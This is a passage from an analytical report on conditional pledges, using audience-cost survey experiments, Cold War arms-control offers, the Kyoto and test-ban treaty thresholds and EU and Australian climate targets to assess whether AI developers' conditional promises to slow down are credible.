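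Aklin and colleagues conclude that conditional pledges appeal mainly to domestic audiences, because they show voters that their leader is seeking a fair deal and will not let other countries take advantage of them. The researchers also consider other reasons governments make so many of these pledges. Leaders may misjudge foreign opinion, they may think reciprocity is simply how one negotiates, or they may be addressing officials and interest groups who follow the talks more closely than the public does.

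Earlier surveys reviewed in the paper differ on how much people care what other countries do. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz studied 26 countries and found that people wanted their own government to do more when others did more, but found little sign that they wanted it to do less when others did less. Michael Bechtel, Kenneth Scheve and Elisabeth van Lieshout found that people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States wanted reciprocity, mainly because they thought it fair. Both findings are compatible with a public that is willing to do its own share even if others don't, but resents having to do their share too.

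These results bear on r, the credit a developer earns by making an offer, which helps determine whether bluffing is worthwhile. An entirely conditional offer seems to earn little credit abroad, so an insincere developer gains little there by making one, and so does a sincere developer unless the offer persuades its rivals to join. Anthropic's June 2026 statement was an offer of this kind, because any slowdown it promised depended on other companies. The climate surveys suggest that people would respond better to a promise with an unconditional part, such as three weeks of outside testing for every new model regardless of what rivals do, and six weeks if they match it.

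But people may judge AI companies differently. They may find a condition more reasonable in AI than in climate policy if they accept that a developer who slows down alone may only give the lead to a more reckless competitor. The climate surveys also gave people a scientific target for judging a pledge, but there is no comparable figure for how many weeks of testing would be a developer's fair share.

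### What leaders lose by breaking their word

The calculation includes both the credit a developer gets for an offer and k, what it loses if the condition is met and it breaks its promise. The historical record is a poor test of Fearon's theory of audience costs, because leaders who expect voters to punish them severely for backing down will avoid doing so, and the cases that would have drawn the most severe punishment never happen.

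Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, presented an invented crisis to 1,127 American adults, who read that one country had sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version, the US president stayed out. In the other, he threatened to use force and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both. Among those who read that the president stayed out, 33% disapproved of how he had handled the situation, compared with 49% of those who read about the empty threat, so the empty threat raised disapproval by 16 percentage points. This effect grew with the level of escalation and was especially clear among politically active citizens.

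A threat is a conditional commitment, and here its condition was met because the invader carried on. The experiment therefore comes quite close to measuring k. However, unlike the president who stayed out, the one who made an empty threat had both threatened force and broken his word. Kertzer and Brutger (2016) separate these in *Decomposing Audience Costs* and call the penalty for making the threat a "belligerence cost". If some of Tomz's respondents disliked the threat itself, the broken promise accounts for less than the full 16 points. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) criticises the scenarios in earlier experiments and questions whether they support the theory.

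A promise to slow down is a promise to refrain from something, so the closest comparison is with a leader who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* reports a survey experiment on this case that builds on Tomz's. Leaders lost support for breaking a promise to stay out, but less than for abandoning a threat. The loss of support for breaking a promise of restraint may therefore be at the lower end of what these experiments measure.

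### When people care more about the policy

Voters may also like what a leader does when he breaks his word. Chaudoin (2014), in *Promises or Policies?*, tested how far this protects leaders who violate trade agreements. About 3,500 Americans, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks, read about an imaginary US company that made metal brackets and was losing customers to a cheaper European competitor. They all read that restricting imports would save jobs at the company. Some also read one of three arguments against restrictions: that they would violate free trade agreements and lead to a lawsuit at the World Trade Organization, that they would cost jobs in construction, or simply that they would do more harm than good. Everyone then learned that the president had restricted imports.

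In Chaudoin's 2012 draft, 68.8% of respondents who read no counterargument approved of the president's decision, compared with 58.0% of those who read that it violated trade agreements. Reading about the violation lowered approval by 10.8 percentage points, but a majority still approved.

This average covers large differences between respondents. Chaudoin also asked whether the government should encourage or discourage trade, and only people with no opinion reacted clearly to the broken agreement. Supporters of free trade mostly disliked the restrictions, and opponents mostly liked them, whether or not they broke an agreement. In a follow-up survey, the risk of foreign retaliation and breaking the law each influenced people more than inconsistency did.

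Chaudoin gives a real example of the same tendency. Kenya joined the International Criminal Court in 2005, and the court later pursued six politicians over violence after an election. In a January 2012 poll, 82% of people in the Nyanza region were happy about this, but only 44% in the Central region were. Chaudoin thinks it highly likely that people were judging the court by whether it was pursuing politicians they liked, rather than by whether Kenya was keeping its promise.

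For AI companies, this suggests that k depends on what the public thinks of the promised policy. If a developer breaks a promise to delay a model, people who wanted the model sooner will forgive it, and people who already distrusted the developer can hardly think much worse of it. The developer has most to lose among people who have not made up their minds about AI, who may also be the least likely to hear about the broken promise.

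The surveys probably also overstate k because Tomz and Chaudoin told respondents directly that the leader had broken his word or violated an agreement, which left little room for the excuses Carson describes. Some British politicians Tomz later interviewed thought elected leaders suffer less than dictators for backing down, because they can push some of the blame onto others. Anyone who makes a conditional promise can likewise blame the parties whose participation it depends on.

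### From voters to the people who run AI companies

A poll on AI could use the same methods. To find out whether the condition matters, the pollster would have to ask one random group whether they would support a slowdown if China joined, and another whether they would support one whatever China did. If 70% said yes in both groups, the condition would add no support. If 70% said yes with the condition and 40% without it, a conditional offer could win over nearly a third of the public. To measure blame, the poll would have to ask a third group to judge a company that had refused published terms, and a fourth to judge one that had never received an offer. The poll would still measure only public opinion, and a developer may care more about the opinions of a few hundred other people.

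Officials are one such audience, and their expectations may matter more than what voters would really do. In Tomz (2009), *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, 47 members of the British parliament considered nearly the same invasion story. Of those who read about an empty threat, 59% expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15% of those who read that the prime minister stayed out. With such a small sample, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere between 19 and 66 percentage points. Still, the result suggests that politicians fear being caught in an empty threat, and a leader who fears a backlash may keep a promise even if no backlash would have come. The study doesn't show what the head of an AI company expects.

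Directors and investors have a financial stake that survey respondents lack. If a company abandons a slowdown and releases a profitable model, its share price may rise. In that case k is negative for this audience, meaning that it rewards the broken promise. Investors may still object for other reasons, such as the risk of a lawsuit or new regulation. Chaudoin's follow-up survey is consistent with this, since retaliation and illegality mattered more than inconsistency even to people with no money at stake.

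Employees could punish a company more directly. They can see whether it is keeping its promise, they often know whether rivals have met the condition, and they can leave for a competitor. More than a thousand of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But signing a statement is much easier than resigning, and an employee with shares in the company also gains if it wins the race. Evidence on their views would have to come from what they do after a company breaks a promise, because answering a hypothetical question doesn't put their salary or shares at risk.

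## Arms-control offers: the historical record on blame and intentions

The United States and the Soviet Union publicly made each other conditional offers during much of the Cold War, and some of the private papers behind those offers are now open. Historians can therefore examine whether a government suffered for refusing an offer, and whether the government that made the offer wanted the other side to accept.

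### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, offered to give them up if other countries accepted international control of atomic energy. He addressed his speech to the other delegates and to "My Fellow Citizens of the World" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the terms of both.

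| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First step | A survey of resources, including those in the Soviet Union | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | In the last stages, once the control system works | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who checks | An international authority that runs dangerous activities and inspects or licenses the rest | A committee under the UN Security Council |
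| Who punishes violators | The UN, with no country able to veto the punishment | Each country under its own laws, with the veto kept for UN action |

The Baruch and Gromyko plans put the dangerous steps in opposite orders. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its resources while the United States still had its bombs. If the Americans then withdrew, they would have learned a great deal while giving up very little. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this option as a hidden American veto. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could reliably check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building its own.

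In July, Gromyko rejected both the international authority and the loss of the veto, according to a press report (*Russia Rejects Plan*, Papers Past). On 30 December the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's main proposals by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a New York Herald Tribune article quoted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

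Some of the governments that voted with Baruch also blamed him, though the vote seemed to leave the blame with Moscow alone. He had given Gromyko three days to agree. Time's *The Inflexibles* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, none of them friendly to Moscow, were unhappy with American inflexibility, and that only Australia and Brazil supported Baruch's demand for an immediate showdown.

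### Clauses meant to be refused

Nogee (1960), in *The diplomacy of disarmament*, reviewed almost fifteen years of disarmament talks and concluded that both sides were playing a game. Each plan contained proposals with wide popular appeal and at least one feature, which Nogee called the "joker", that the other side could not accept. When the other side rejected the plan, the proposer could accuse it of opposing disarmament altogether. Nogee and John Spanier developed the argument in a 1962 book, *The Politics of Disarmament*.

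The joker in the Soviet plan, the condition the other side was bound to reject, was the demand that the United States give up its bombs without a workable system of control. Nogee thought the joker in Baruch's plan was the demand that the permanent members of the Security Council give up their veto over punishments. The original American draft, which a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had overseen, did not include this demand. The Americans also knew that Moscow would object. When the Soviet Union agreed in December 1945 to create the UN Atomic Energy Commission, it insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters, according to a US government history published by OSTI, the Energy Department's information office.

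The United States also did not need the clause. If a country broke the treaty and then vetoed its own punishment, the others could still act together in self-defence, as the UN Charter allows, lacking only the Council's endorsement. Henry Wallace, a member of President Truman's cabinet, said much the same in public in September 1946. The demand made a refusal less informative, as did the clause in the earlier example that gave Ash's engineers access to every rival's models.

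In the talks about troop numbers, agreement did not follow when one side gave way. In May 1955 the Soviet Union accepted almost exactly the limits that Western governments had proposed, which were 1 to 1.5 million men each for itself, the United States and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. But it also required countries to close their military bases abroad, which for the West meant dissolving its alliances. When Soviet negotiators pressed for the same limits in 1956, the United States rejected them and asked for 2.5 million. In 1957 the Soviet Union accepted 2.5 million, but only if a second stage cut the limit to 1.5 million. According to Nogee, the negotiators could safely move closer on one point because another still prevented agreement.

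Nogee did not think that every joker was a trick. Some may have been bargaining points, and others may have survived because officials within one government had not settled their disagreements. One way to test a joker is to accept everything else and see whether the proposer drops it. The Soviet Union never tried this with the Baruch Plan because it objected to much more than the veto clause. But the United States never offered to drop that clause either, and Nogee questioned whether Congress would have approved the plan if Moscow had accepted it.

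### Sincere offers and a real disagreement

Others have viewed the American offer as sincere. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study that Congress published in the 1970s, presents it as an early and serious attempt to control atomic weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe also conclude that the experts who wrote the original draft, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, believed it could work.

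On this reading, the dispute over the order of steps was enough to prevent agreement, even if neither side planted a joker. If both governments had sincerely wanted to abolish the bomb, the Soviets would still have been afraid to show their resources to the only country that had it, and the Americans would still have been afraid to disarm first. Nogee's own evidence partly supports this. He thought the Soviet fear of inspection was justified because the West was already fairly open and the Soviet Union was not, so inspections would reveal far more to the West than to Moscow.

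The Soviet archives suggest that Stalin, at least, did not want the bargain. In August 1945 he had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* finds from telegrams between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that both followed the negotiations closely, though this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

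American intentions are harder to summarise because officials disagreed and changed their minds. In late 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wanted concessions from Moscow in exchange for atomic information. By September 1945 he favoured an agreement that asked the Soviet Union only to refrain from building a bomb. Truman was attracted to international control in early 1946 but had lost interest by mid-year. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians think that Baruch was only weakly committed to international control, if at all, and that some officials planned to blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed.

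One government can contain both sincere and insincere supporters of an offer, although the signalling models treat whoever makes it as one or the other. Oppenheimer intended the original proposal to prevent an arms race, but some of those who took it over saw it as a way to look reasonable while keeping the American lead. They also thought failure would do little harm, because General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it tested one in August 1949.

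Fear of blame changed what Soviet diplomats proposed. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to their delegation, warned that seeming to oppose any verification weakened their position. In November Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals on the same grounds, and Stalin agreed to add a call for permanent international inspection. The Soviet Union submitted a plan with inspection in 1947, though Stalin's bomb programme continued throughout. A scientific adviser from the period, writing in the bulletin of the UN's nuclear agency (IAEA, 1986), thought that a Soviet proposal from that year closely resembled the Non-Proliferation Treaty of two decades later.

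Public opinion also made Baruch less flexible. He watched for even small shifts in support for his plan, and after repeatedly telling Americans that abolishing the veto was essential, he could hardly abandon the idea. Fearon's theory treats a public stand as a way to make a promise credible, but Baruch's committed him to the clause that made agreement less likely.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

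A nuclear test ban was a much smaller bargain, since neither side would have to give up any weapons. It was also popular, because people around the world feared radioactive fallout. As early as May 1954, President Eisenhower told his advisers, "We could put [the Russians] on the spot if we accepted a moratorium," according to records published by the National Security Archive.

In June 1957 Moscow agreed to international control posts on Soviet territory, after years of resisting them. Less than three weeks later, the Western powers demanded that any test ban also include an end to the production of nuclear material for weapons. Nogee calls this demand the American "joker". On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing unilaterally. It had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to begin one, so Moscow gave up little at first by pausing, and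 the pause made the American tests look worse. An AI developer that offered to pause training the week after finishing its largest model would raise the same suspicion about its timing.

The United States and Britain kept testing that summer. In August Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of talks in Geneva on 31 October, if the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviet Union resumed testing in the autumn and carried out two more tests in the first days of November, after the talks had begun. Eisenhower announced that these two tests released him from his offer, but he kept to the suspension, and none of the three countries tested for almost three years.

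The United States and the Soviet Union had paused nuclear testing through separate declarations, without a treaty. By January 1960 the United States had announced that it was free to resume testing after giving notice. The Soviet Union had indicated that its own pause would not apply if any Western power tested, presumably including France. France exploded its first bomb the next month. The Soviet condition for resuming had then been met, but the Soviet Union waited another eighteen months. The condition gave Moscow an excuse to resume whenever it wanted, but did not determine what it did.

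Meanwhile, negotiators in Geneva could not agree on how to verify a permanent test ban. In 1958 scientists from both sides had jointly described a control system. The Americans then reported that underground explosions were harder to detect than the scientists had thought, and that a test in a large enough cavity might look like an earthquake. Soviet experts largely rejected these findings, and the two sides could not settle how many inspections to allow each year. As a result, neither side could be sure that the other was keeping its word.

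On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It began two days later, and on 30 October it exploded a bomb that American officials estimated at fifty megatons, according to a chronology in documents collected by the advocacy group ICAAD.

American intelligence analysts tried to explain the Soviet decision to resume nuclear testing in a secret estimate of 7 September, which the U.S. State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) reproduces. They pointed to military reasons, above all the development of missile defences, and to the Berlin crisis, in which Moscow wanted to look strong. They also thought Soviet leaders had expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. When it had not done so by July or August, Moscow had to choose between waiting and taking the blame itself.

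If the analysts were right, the fear of blame prolonged the moratorium until the military and political reasons for testing became strong enough to outweigh it. The estimate is evidence of what Americans believed about Soviet motives, not of what Soviet leaders said among themselves. Washington was also preparing to test, and in early August the White House had asked for a standby plan to resume, according to the list of documents in the U.S. State Department's *August 1961*.

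The Soviet Union drew less blame than one might expect. Its announcement came two days before a conference of non-aligned countries in Belgrade. The analysts thought Moscow preferred to act before the conference condemned testing, and hoped that frightened neutral governments would press the United States for concessions because it was more responsive to public opinion. According to another chronology in the ICAAD collection, the conference sent messages to both Kennedy and Khrushchev asking them to meet, rather than only to the government that had broken the moratorium. On 5 September Kennedy ordered American tests to resume. The United States could now test without taking most of the blame for ending the moratorium, because the Soviet Union had already taken it.

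Allied governments blamed Moscow for the whole history of the talks. In *Statement by the Prime Minister*, Menzies (1961) told the Australian parliament that Western governments had proposed in July 1957 that experts meet to discuss inspection, and that the Soviet Union had not responded. Nogee's history of the same summer includes the Soviet concession in June and the new Western condition in July. Both accounts are accurate but incomplete, and which government a listener blamed would depend on which account they heard.

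American officials drew a lesson about verification, and in October 1961 Glenn Seaborg, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed another uncontrolled moratorium, according to the U.S. State Department's *October 1961*. The treaty the three governments signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect violations from outside the others' territory. It did not ban underground tests. Eisenhower had suggested a narrower version in 1959 because it would not need elaborate controls.

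### Gorbachev stops testing alone

By the 1980s the American and Soviet governments each expected the other's public offers to be propaganda. According to an analysis of the Geneva talks on nuclear and space weapons, written during the talks and published by the Nautilus Institute (2012), each side publicly proposed terms it knew the other would refuse. In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader four months earlier, made a different kind of offer. The Soviet Union would pause all nuclear testing from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and would continue the pause into the next year if the United States joined.

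President Reagan refused and instead invited Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada. American officials pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy round of testing, so it would lose little from a five-month pause. This objection was reasonable in August 1985, but it weakened as Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times while the Americans kept testing. The Soviet Union did not resume testing until February 1987, after the first American test of that year. In Quek's terms, the moratorium had an installment cost, which grew with every month that Soviet weapons designers went without tests. A government interested only in publicity could have taken the credit in 1985 and resumed testing in January 1986, when the original offer ran out.

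Gorbachev also gave up some secrecy. In 1986 he let American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. They had no Soviet explosions to record during the moratorium, so he risked less than he would have by letting them monitor a live test. Still, Soviet governments had resisted foreign monitoring for decades.

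These steps are good evidence that Gorbachev really wanted a test ban, but he may have had several reasons, including Soviet self-interest. A ban would have saved money and hindered American research on new weapons, including parts of Reagan's missile defence programme. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, saw a similar motive in a different Soviet offer. Its *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* described proposed cuts in strategic weapons as bait to stop the missile defence programme.

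The moratorium also clarified why the United States refused. The Reagan administration repeated the long-standing American objection that a test ban could not be verified, but it also said the country had to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence. Better monitoring could have answered the first objection but not the second. The refusal therefore showed something about American aims, but it did not reveal bad faith, because the administration openly said it wanted to keep testing.

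Refusing caused Reagan some political trouble at home. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop all but the smallest American nuclear tests for a year if the Soviet Union observed the same limit and accepted monitoring. The House dropped the measure in October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland. In return, Reagan promised to ask the Senate to approve two older treaties that limited the size of underground explosions, but he did not give up any tests.

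### Measuring each other's explosions

The older of those treaties, which the two countries had signed in 1974, limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. The United States had not ratified it, partly because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from a distance. In 1987 the two governments agreed to test their measuring methods together.

In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada in August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan a month later. The Americans preferred to measure an explosion's power with a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, which allowed them to measure the wave's speed and work out the power. Soviet experts preferred to use seismic waves, which instruments can record from far away. Using both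 methods on the same explosions let each side see how accurate the other's method was. In 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules, and two treaties limiting the size of underground nuclear explosions entered into force. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as a case in which rivals advanced arms control by working together on verification.

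The experiment was closer to Reagan's invitation of 1985 than to Gorbachev's offer. It helped the two governments enforce a limit on the size of tests, but both kept testing. The moratorium may have helped by getting Soviet officials used to foreign instruments, but the wider improvement in relations probably mattered as much. Gorbachev announced another pause in October 1991, and the following year Congress stopped American testing, which led towards the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The Soviet Union had dissolved before Congress acted, so the American decision cannot simply be credited to Gorbachev's offer.

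### What made an offer informative

Gorbachev's offer was stronger evidence of his intentions than Baruch's because he carried out his side of it before the Americans had agreed to anything. Baruch promised future concessions that depended on a Soviet acceptance he had little reason to expect, so someone bluffing could have made the same offer while giving up almost nothing. The Soviet announcement of March 1958 falls in between, because Moscow did stop testing but had little left to test at the time.

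How a government delivered an offer also mattered. In June 1986 the Los Angeles Times (1986) described American complaints that Soviet proposals on nuclear missiles were vague and meant to turn Western opinion against the administration. The newspaper took the latest Soviet concessions more seriously because they responded directly to earlier American proposals and because Moscow had sent them privately before publishing them. This complicates the case for publishing terms, since publication lets outsiders judge an offer, but a government that wants agreement more than public approval has a reason to approach its rival privately first.

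Blame had limited effects. It changed the wording of Soviet proposals in 1946, probably influenced the timing of the Soviet announcement in 1961, and helped to produce a vote in Congress in 1986. It did not persuade any government in these episodes to give up a weapons programme or a series of tests that it thought important. It also constrained the side that had to answer to voters more than the other side. If AI companies respond in the same way, the threat of blame may persuade them to improve their terms or delay an announcement, but is unlikely by itself to make them give up a model they consider essential.

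### The limits of a few famous cases

Three episodes involving the same two rivals cannot show how often conditional offers work. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the attempt to control atomic energy is a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. They also relied mainly on American sources, because historians have written much less about the Soviet side. Gromyko assessed Stalin's intentions forty years after the talks, when he had his own reputation to consider.

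The selection of cases also favours conflict, because offers that rivals quietly accept attract less attention than offers that end in accusations, and because these offers concerned the most important weapon either side had. In December 1959, during the test moratorium, the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries agreed to keep military activity out of Antarctica. They let one another's inspectors visit any part of the continent at any time, which was far more access than Moscow would allow at home. Nogee thought agreement was easier because Antarctica had little military value.

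## Treaties with participation thresholds and conditional targets

Baruch, Eisenhower and Gorbachev made their offers in speeches and announcements, and each could later reinterpret what he had asked for. Governments have also used treaties, official targets and laws to make commitments that depend on other countries' participation. Some of these conditions specify an exact number or list of members, while others require only "comparable" effort.

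### A threshold measured in emissions

The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that governments adopted in December 1997, limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries. Under Article 25 (United Nations Treaty Collection, *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*), the treaty would take effect ninety days after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrial countries that accounted for at least 55% of all industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

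The treaty text, UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol*, includes a table of each industrial country's 1990 emissions for this purpose, so anyone could add up the shares. The United States had 36.1% of the total, Russia 17.4%, Japan 8.5% and Australia 2.1%. When President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001, the other industrial countries still had 63.9%, which was 8.9 points above the 55% threshold.

| Industrial countries that stay out | Share of 1990 emissions left | Can the treaty take effect? |
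| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 63.9% | yes |
| United States, Australia | 61.8% | yes |
| United States, Australia, Japan | 53.3% | no |
| United States, Australia, Russia | 44.4% | no |

After the American decision, the Kyoto Protocol could not take effect without Russia, and once Australia had refused, it could not take effect without Japan either. Australia did not ratify until December 2007, according to the encyclopedia article *Kyoto Protocol*, and the treaty took effect without it. A reference article by EBSCO therefore overstates the requirement when it says that every other industrial country had to ratify.

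Russia benefited from its position. Its target was to keep emissions at the 1990 level, and they had already fallen by about a third when the Soviet economy collapsed, so it did not have to make cuts and could expect to have spare allowances to sell. In 2001 negotiators roughly doubled the credit it could claim for its forests. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to enter the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said the same day that Russia would speed up ratification. Russia ratified that November. The timing suggests a bargain, though Russia might have ratified anyway because the treaty required so little of it. Russia had no reason to reveal this while others were still willing to offer concessions.

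The Kyoto Protocol took effect on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption. Fricker reported that by then it had 128 parties and that 30 industrial countries had binding targets. The threshold determined when those targets became binding, but it could not prevent countries from withdrawing, as Canada did in 2012.

If the negotiators had chosen a threshold of 65%, the American refusal alone would have stopped the treaty. With the threshold at 55%, the treaty survived, but the United States could benefit from other countries' cuts without making any. The three developers in the testing game faced the same choice between "all three" and "at least two". Weighting members by size also means that one large refusal lets the next largest member demand more in return for joining. An agreement among AI developers that took effect once its members controlled a certain share of the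 industry's computing power would have the same weakness.

### Forty-four names

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It will take effect 180 days after all 44 named states have ratified it, and no other state can substitute for one that refuses. According to Kommersant's Russian fact sheet *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, the list is based on International Atomic Energy Agency data and covers countries with nuclear weapons or the potential to build them. By November 2026, 179 states had ratified the treaty, including only 35 of the 44.

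The treaty still lacks ratification by nine named states. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023.

The list was a compromise between governments that did not want to give up testing while certain others could still test. The United States would have accepted a rule requiring the five recognised nuclear powers and a number of other states, according to The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*. China insisted on including India, Israel and Pakistan. Russia would not join without China, and Britain also demanded the longer list.

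India objected that a treaty could not make entry into force depend on a state that did not want to sign, and said it would never sign while the rule remained. Early in 1996 it had also proposed tying the treaty's entry into force to a timetable for nuclear disarmament, as the Acronym Institute reported at the time. Egypt has since made a similar connection, calling it unviable to press for the test ban without also dealing with the states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. Naming a state in the entry-into-force rule gives it a veto, which it can use to bargain over other matters.

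The named states have also added their own unwritten conditions. Russia said it revoked its ratification to "mirror" the American position, according to the Arms Control Association. An older article from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation predicted that China would probably ratify if the United States did. But the first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification, so governments that might ratify after the United States have no American ratification to follow.

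When a treaty requires every state on a long list to ratify, it can be unlikely to take effect even if each state is willing. If each of 44 states independently had a 98% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would do so would be only 41%. With five states, it would be 90%. Requiring every leading developer to take part is therefore less demanding than the test-ban rule, as long as the list stays short and each company on it is necessary.

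### What the unmet condition prevented

The treaty is not in force, so nobody can demand an inspection at the site of a suspected test. This matters because President Trump accused Russia and China in late 2025 of conducting tests, which both deny. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised such an inspection in Namibia. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing to carry out the treaty, told Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* that real inspections would become possible only after entry into force.

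The signatories have built most of the treaty's monitoring network despite the missing ratifications. At the end of 2025, 293 of the 321 planned monitoring stations were in place and certified, including one in China certified that year, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Russia hosts 32 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories and has continued to send their data to Vienna since revoking its ratification. Floyd writes in *Less testing was a choice* that the network can detect an explosion equal to 500 tonnes of TNT, about 3% of the power of the Hiroshima bomb, and that it picked up every test North Korea declared.

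The missing ratifications also did not lead to a return to regular testing. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen afterwards. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three named states that never signed, are known to have tested since then. International law obliges states that sign a treaty not to defeat its purpose, and Russia still has that duty. Russia has also said it will not test as long as the United States does not, according to ThePrint.

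The treaty was only partly responsible, since the Soviet Union and the United States had already stopped testing before it existed, and a state with a large arsenal and good computer models has less need to test. But signatories could monitor one another without waiting for the last ratification. AI developers could similarly build shared methods of verification, or give evaluators access, before a limit on the pace of development takes effect. Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden progress suggests that early monitoring would also make restraint easier to sustain.

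### Europe's 30% and Australia's three targets

Unlike a threshold, a conditional target commits a government to one level of effort whatever others do, and to more if others do enough. Before and after the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009, the European Union and Australia set such targets for 2020.

| Target for 2020 | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| EU: 20% below 1990 | None |
| EU: 30% below 1990 | A global agreement in which other developed countries commit to "comparable" cuts and developing countries contribute "adequately", given their responsibilities and capabilities |
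| Australia: 5% below 2000 | None |
| Australia: up to 15% below 2000 | A weaker global agreement in which major developing economies substantially restrain emissions and advanced economies make commitments comparable to Australia's |
| Australia: 25% below 2000 | An ambitious global agreement able to stabilise greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million or lower |

Someone still had to judge whether a set of national promises could reach the level named in Australia's 25% condition, even though the number made that condition look more exact than the others. Judging whether cuts were "comparable" was harder still, because the result depended on the base year. The United States offered to cut its emissions to about 17% below their 2005 level, which was only about 4% below their 1990 level. Europe's unconditional target was 20% below 1990. Europe and the United States could each describe their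 own method of comparison as fair.

Japan also offered to cut emissions to 25% below 1990 levels if all the major economies joined a fair and effective agreement. Europe, Australia and Japan were therefore each waiting partly for the others. Heitzig's rule for combining offers could have resolved circular dependence like this if the conditions had been numerical, but it could not be applied to the terms "fair", "adequate" and "comparable".

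The EU itself judged whether its condition had been met, and it never moved to the 30% target. Its emissions in 2020 were still roughly 30% below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic. This suggests that the extra ten percentage points were a smaller sacrifice than they appeared when the EU was asking other countries for commitments in return, but it does not prove that a 30% target would have been easy to meet, since the pandemic was unforeseen.

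In 2014 Australia's Climate Change Authority, an independent body that advised the government, concluded that the conditions for going beyond 5% had been met and recommended a target of at least 15%. By then Australia had a new government that opposed much of its predecessor's climate policy, and it kept the 5% target. An independent ruling on a condition achieves little if the party that made the promise can ignore it. A developer that appoints an outside panel to decide whether its rivals have complied should therefore say that it will accept the panel's decision.

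### Could Europe's offer have moved the others?

The European offer might have failed even with clearer terms. In *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?* (2012), Arild Underdal and colleagues examined whether a promise by a major actor such as the EU could induce the United States, China, India or Japan to do more. They first estimated how an emission cut by one of these actors would change the others' costs of cutting. They then considered how domestic politics affected what the EU and the United States were willing to contribute.

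A cut by any of the actors lowered the costs of all the others, which widened the range of agreements that everyone could accept. But the savings seemed too small to bring about a significant change of policy. Suppose a deeper cut would cost a country 10 and bring it benefits worth 6. If Europe's action lowers the cost to 9, the country is closer to agreeing but will still refuse. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

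Emissions trading could reduce the total cost further, but it would also move wealth from some countries to others. Domestic politics made agreement harder still by giving extra weight to powerful groups that would lose from stricter climate policy, so a deal that benefits a country as a whole can still fail there.

The offer was also small. Ten per cent of Europe's 1990 emissions was about half a billion tonnes a year, or roughly 1% of world emissions in 2010. No large emitter would restructure its energy supply for that alone, though one might have done so as part of a bargain with several others. Small promises also had little effect in the laboratory experiment by Helland and colleagues. One AI developer's promise to slow down might be worth more to its rivals, because a pause by the leader directly reduces the pressure on them.

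### When Europe got its condition, and when it gave way

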